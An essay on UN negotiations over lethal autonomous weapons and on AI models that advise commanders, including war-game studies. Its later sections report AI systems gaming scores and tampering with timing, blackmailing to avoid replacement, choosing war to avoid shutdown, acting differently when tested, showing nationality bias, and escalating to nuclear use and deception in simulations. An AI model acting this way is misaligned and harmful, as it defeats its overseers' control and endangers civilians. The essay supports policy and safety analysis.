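The governments that met in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had agreed only to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met every year since, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but the principles were not binding.

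Much of the argument was about definitions. In 2018 China proposed defining autonomous weapons by a list of features, which included being impossible to switch off and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. This sounds more like the machine AI safety researchers feared than like any existing drone. A country could ban such weapons without giving up any it owned. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that thresholds of this kind exclude most of the AI weapons already in use.

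In 2023 governments asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let work begin without a commitment to a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated and repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

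The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after the chair stopped the clock and called delegates back for an evening session. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey agreed to the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and would not lead to a binding treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text incomplete but good enough to start negotiating.

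### Which uses the definition covers

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

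A drone that circles over a valley and attacks any man with a rifle meets the definition, even if an officer told it to look for rifles. By the chair's account, it may not meet the definition if the officer picked the specific targets himself, such as one particular formation. The chair also said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. A drone that can attack without approval therefore seems to meet the definition even while its operator is approving every shot.

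Target-listing software such as Lavender falls outside the definition if an officer approves each name and a pilot then drops the bomb, because both intervene. The definition sets no minimum for how carefully they must look, so the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described would be enough. In the December draft of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), governments were to prevent automation bias "as much as possible", but only in autonomous weapons. The definition therefore leaves out systems in which a person approves each attack, although the bias also does great damage there.

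Sari thinks the final wording may reach further than its drafters intended. Earlier versions covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. This excluded, for example, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any sensor can find a target and any launcher can fire, an analysis program might count as part of the weapon because it could contribute to an attack. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Even Sari's reading is hard to apply to a language model that writes an assessment for a general, because the general then decides what to do.

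### AI that advises commanders

Armed forces already have models for summarising reports and supporting command and targeting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese army's ChatBIT among the systems that developers have demonstrated for these tasks. They count Project Maven, which Google left in 2018, as deployed.

Futurists recognised early that an AI could be dangerous through its advice alone. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a confined superintelligence could give its keepers "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Diplomats did not have to believe in superintelligence to worry about the more ordinary risk that a tired staff officer would forward whatever a model recommended.

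Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom teaches at the US Army War College, propose regulating military systems by how they behave. A system would get extra oversight if it met two criteria. First, it must rely on machine learning in a way that makes it prone to typical machine learning faults, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings or getting worse after deployment. Second, at least one function that requires AI must contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises that function.

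The two approaches give different answers in some typical cases:

| Use | UN wording of September 2026 | Criteria of Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A drone uses a neural network to find and attack armed men by itself | Covered | Covered |
| A munition from the 1980s searches for radar signals and attacks their source | Covered if people are likely to die | Not covered |
| Software lists suspects, an officer approves them and a pilot attacks | Not covered | Covered |
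| A language model recommends a bombing campaign to a general | Not covered | Covered |
| A language model schedules deliveries of food to a base | Not covered | Not covered |

They also want governments to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, even under human supervision, and to ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy. They would forbid "AI generals", models that give orders to human soldiers. For everything else, they want shared testing standards that a voluntary group of governments would keep up to date.

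The main advantage of the criteria is that they cover software like Lavender. But they may also cover an officer who asks a chatbot which shell to use against a bunker, and nobody could review every such question. The ban on AI generals is too narrow, because a commander who passes on a model's plan unchanged is still formally the one giving the orders. Each government would also test its own systems, so its rivals would have to trust the results.

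A harder problem is that Simmons-Edler and colleagues put good performance ahead of understanding how a model works. That is sensible for their example, a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, because a realistic desert test would expose the fault. But a language model may recognise a test and respond differently. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) concerns this effect, and if it is common, a model could pass every test and still give different advice in a war. AI safety researchers have studied this problem for years, so they would have been useful to anyone writing the standards.

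### Approving the actions of a system with the wrong goal

Suppose an army uses a planning model to reduce attacks on a valley road, which now number 20 a month. Each day the model recommends a target, and an officer approves or rejects it. One day the candidates are an isolated weapons store and a bridge that fighters use. Destroying the store should cut the attacks to 17 a month. Destroying the bridge should cut them to 12, mainly because 3,000 farmers who need it to reach their market would have to leave, and the fighters would lose the people who feed and hide them. The model ranks targets only by the expected number of attacks, so it recommends the bridge.

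The officer checks that fighters use the bridge and that nobody will be crossing it at the time of the strike, then approves it. After a few months of such decisions, the attacks have almost stopped and the valley is almost empty. Although a person approved every strike, together they have driven out the farmers, which nobody intended.

A very small omission can cause this. Suppose a target's score is the number of attacks a month plus *w* for each person driven out, and lower scores are better. The weapons store scores 17 and the bridge scores 12 + 3,000*w*, so the store is better if *w* is more than 5/3,000, or 1/600. If the army considers driving out 600 people even slightly worse than one extra attack a month, it should prefer the store. The model ranks the bridge above the store because nobody gave it a value for *w*, which is the same as setting *w* to zero.

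This is misalignment, although the model is neither malicious nor especially clever. Armies have made the same mistake without AI. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to count dead civilians as fighters. A good staff officer could catch the model's error by asking to see the rejected target and the reasons for the ranking. But an officer whose only job is to decide whether each strike is lawful will approve the strike on the bridge, because the error is in the choice between two lawful strikes.

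A model can also improve a measurement without improving the thing being measured. If the army counts reported attacks, closing the outposts that report them may lower the count more than any strike would. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a similar case. It had asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own and interfered with the timing. Anyone who relied on the score to approve the work would have missed the cheating.

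The same month, Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several companies worked as email assistants at fictional firms. When Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and knew of no such case in real use. The results show that models could act this way, but not how often they would do so in an army's headquarters.

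Tests of newer models in military settings are less rigorous. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal experiment from November, put five models in charge of countries in a crisis. Fitoussi reports that Grok would take its country into a war to avoid being switched off, which is roughly what Omohundro's theory predicts. In another scenario, an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians in the model's country, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian.

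Fitoussi could not reproduce this in Claude Opus 5.5 and found it only weakly in the smaller Haiku 5.5, so it does not hold for all language models. Still, an officer who saw one of these recommendations would have no reason to suspect a bias, because it becomes visible only when someone compares many cases that are identical except for nationality.

The diplomats came closest to addressing misalignment with a rule in the December 2025 draft that an autonomous weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. This would help if a drone gave itself a new goal, but it would not have helped in the valley, where the model kept exactly to the goal it had. Turkey also read the final version of the rule as allowing autonomous functions for self-protection within a mission that a person had authorised. Designers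 may have good reasons to want self-protection, but it is one of the tendencies Omohundro warned about.

Other parts of the draft would help whatever caused a weapon to go wrong. Under these provisions, governments should limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can attack, and should make sure that someone can deactivate it in time. An AI safety researcher would probably ask for much the same. Campaigners and diplomats derived these limits from the laws of war, without a theory of how AI might pursue the wrong goals, so they did not extend them to software that only recommends targets.

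### Language models in war games

People who worked on autonomous weapons had considered escalation. Altmann and Gubrud had written about it for years, and Scharre had compared it to a flash crash. But they were mostly thinking of machines firing on one another, and language models raised the possibility that a machine could advise a leader to attack.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The games began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and the countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated in some way, often unpredictably, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used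 nuclear weapons. The model most likely to do so was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which an army would be unlikely to use as an adviser.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Later in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' choices.

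Newer models reason much better, but this has not made them less aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked the opponent than made it back down, and no model gave in, though some reduced the violence. Each leader could announce one thing and do another, and remembered earlier surprises. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the models tried deception and intimidation and wrote some 760,000 words of reasoning.

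It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to a real crisis, because nobody dies in a simulation and a model that treats it as a game may just be trying to win. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used that ambiguity deliberately. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine would play a board game in which two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. Each country picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch eliminates Beta and ends the game, so launching is always Alpha's best move.

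A launch in this game may therefore show only that the model interpreted the rules correctly. The more worrying result is that the model's decision changed with the language of the prompt, even when the researchers fixed the earlier rounds and left it only one decision. The paper's title suggests that a nuclear strike was less likely when the prompt was in Japanese. Whatever the right answer is, a sound adviser would not change it because the question had been translated.

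Nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from, as League and Dawson (2026) concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Models might have learned it from histories and novels about war, or the game's designers might have put it into the rules and instructions. A developer could try to train the tendency out of a model, whereas a badly designed game would only need rewriting.

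Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, also warns that when a language model both plays a country and umpires the game, it decides what the country attempts and what happens as a result, so a biased umpire can produce a war that no player wanted. Matlin argues that no such game should influence military planning without an auditable safety case, though games are a good way to look for faults in models that advise people.

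Policy researchers have started to study this more systematically. On 3 December 2026, Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, released a benchmark of questions about nuclear policy. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), its scenarios cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise doesn't settle who or what will advise those people.

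The CCW would have been an awkward place to address this problem because it restricts particular weapons, and a model that wrongly advises a president to start a war is not a weapon. Campaigners could have raised the problem elsewhere, but a better definition of autonomous weapons in Geneva could not have solved it.

### Whether a broader treaty was possible

In November 2026 the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, even on the narrow subject of autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already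 covered the technology.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who works for a group that wants a treaty, describes the final night. According to Løvold, Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day. Late on Friday, the majority gave up its demand for a protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By two in the morning, the draft no longer specified whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

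The conference instead asked the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. In the 2021 mandate, reprinted by the United Nations (2022), governments had also told the group to "elaborate, by consensus", but only "possible measures". The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a significant step forward. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had supported a ban since 2015, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments were content to talk "for the 14th year".

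This outcome gives some support to the campaigners' decision to keep the subject narrow. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" for weapons that kill without human approval, so it was even less likely to accept it for software that writes reports. Some of the treaty's supporters use such software and might have withdrawn if the treaty had covered it. But the narrow definition was supposed to make agreement possible, and after twelve years it had not produced a treaty. If the majority now goes outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines, it could choose a wider scope, but the countries that matter most would probably not take part.

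In the early years, campaigners had good reason to avoid general AI, because raising it could have damaged their credibility. Britain told the 2015 meeting that autonomous weapons might never exist, and talk of machines with their own goals would have strengthened its case. In 2013, nobody could buy a language model capable of advising a general. This defence is weaker after 2022, when such models became widely available. The wider subject still received some attention. Human Rights Watch examined Israel's targeting software in 2024, and governments have discussed military AI more broadly at a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023, though these have produced only voluntary commitments.

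Some members of the campaign's circle had also connected general AI with military work long before. In 1997, Gubrud gave analysing intelligence and planning a battle as examples of work for general AI, and the UN definition leaves out both. But the principles he drafted for ICRAC in 2010 centred on who may decide to use force.
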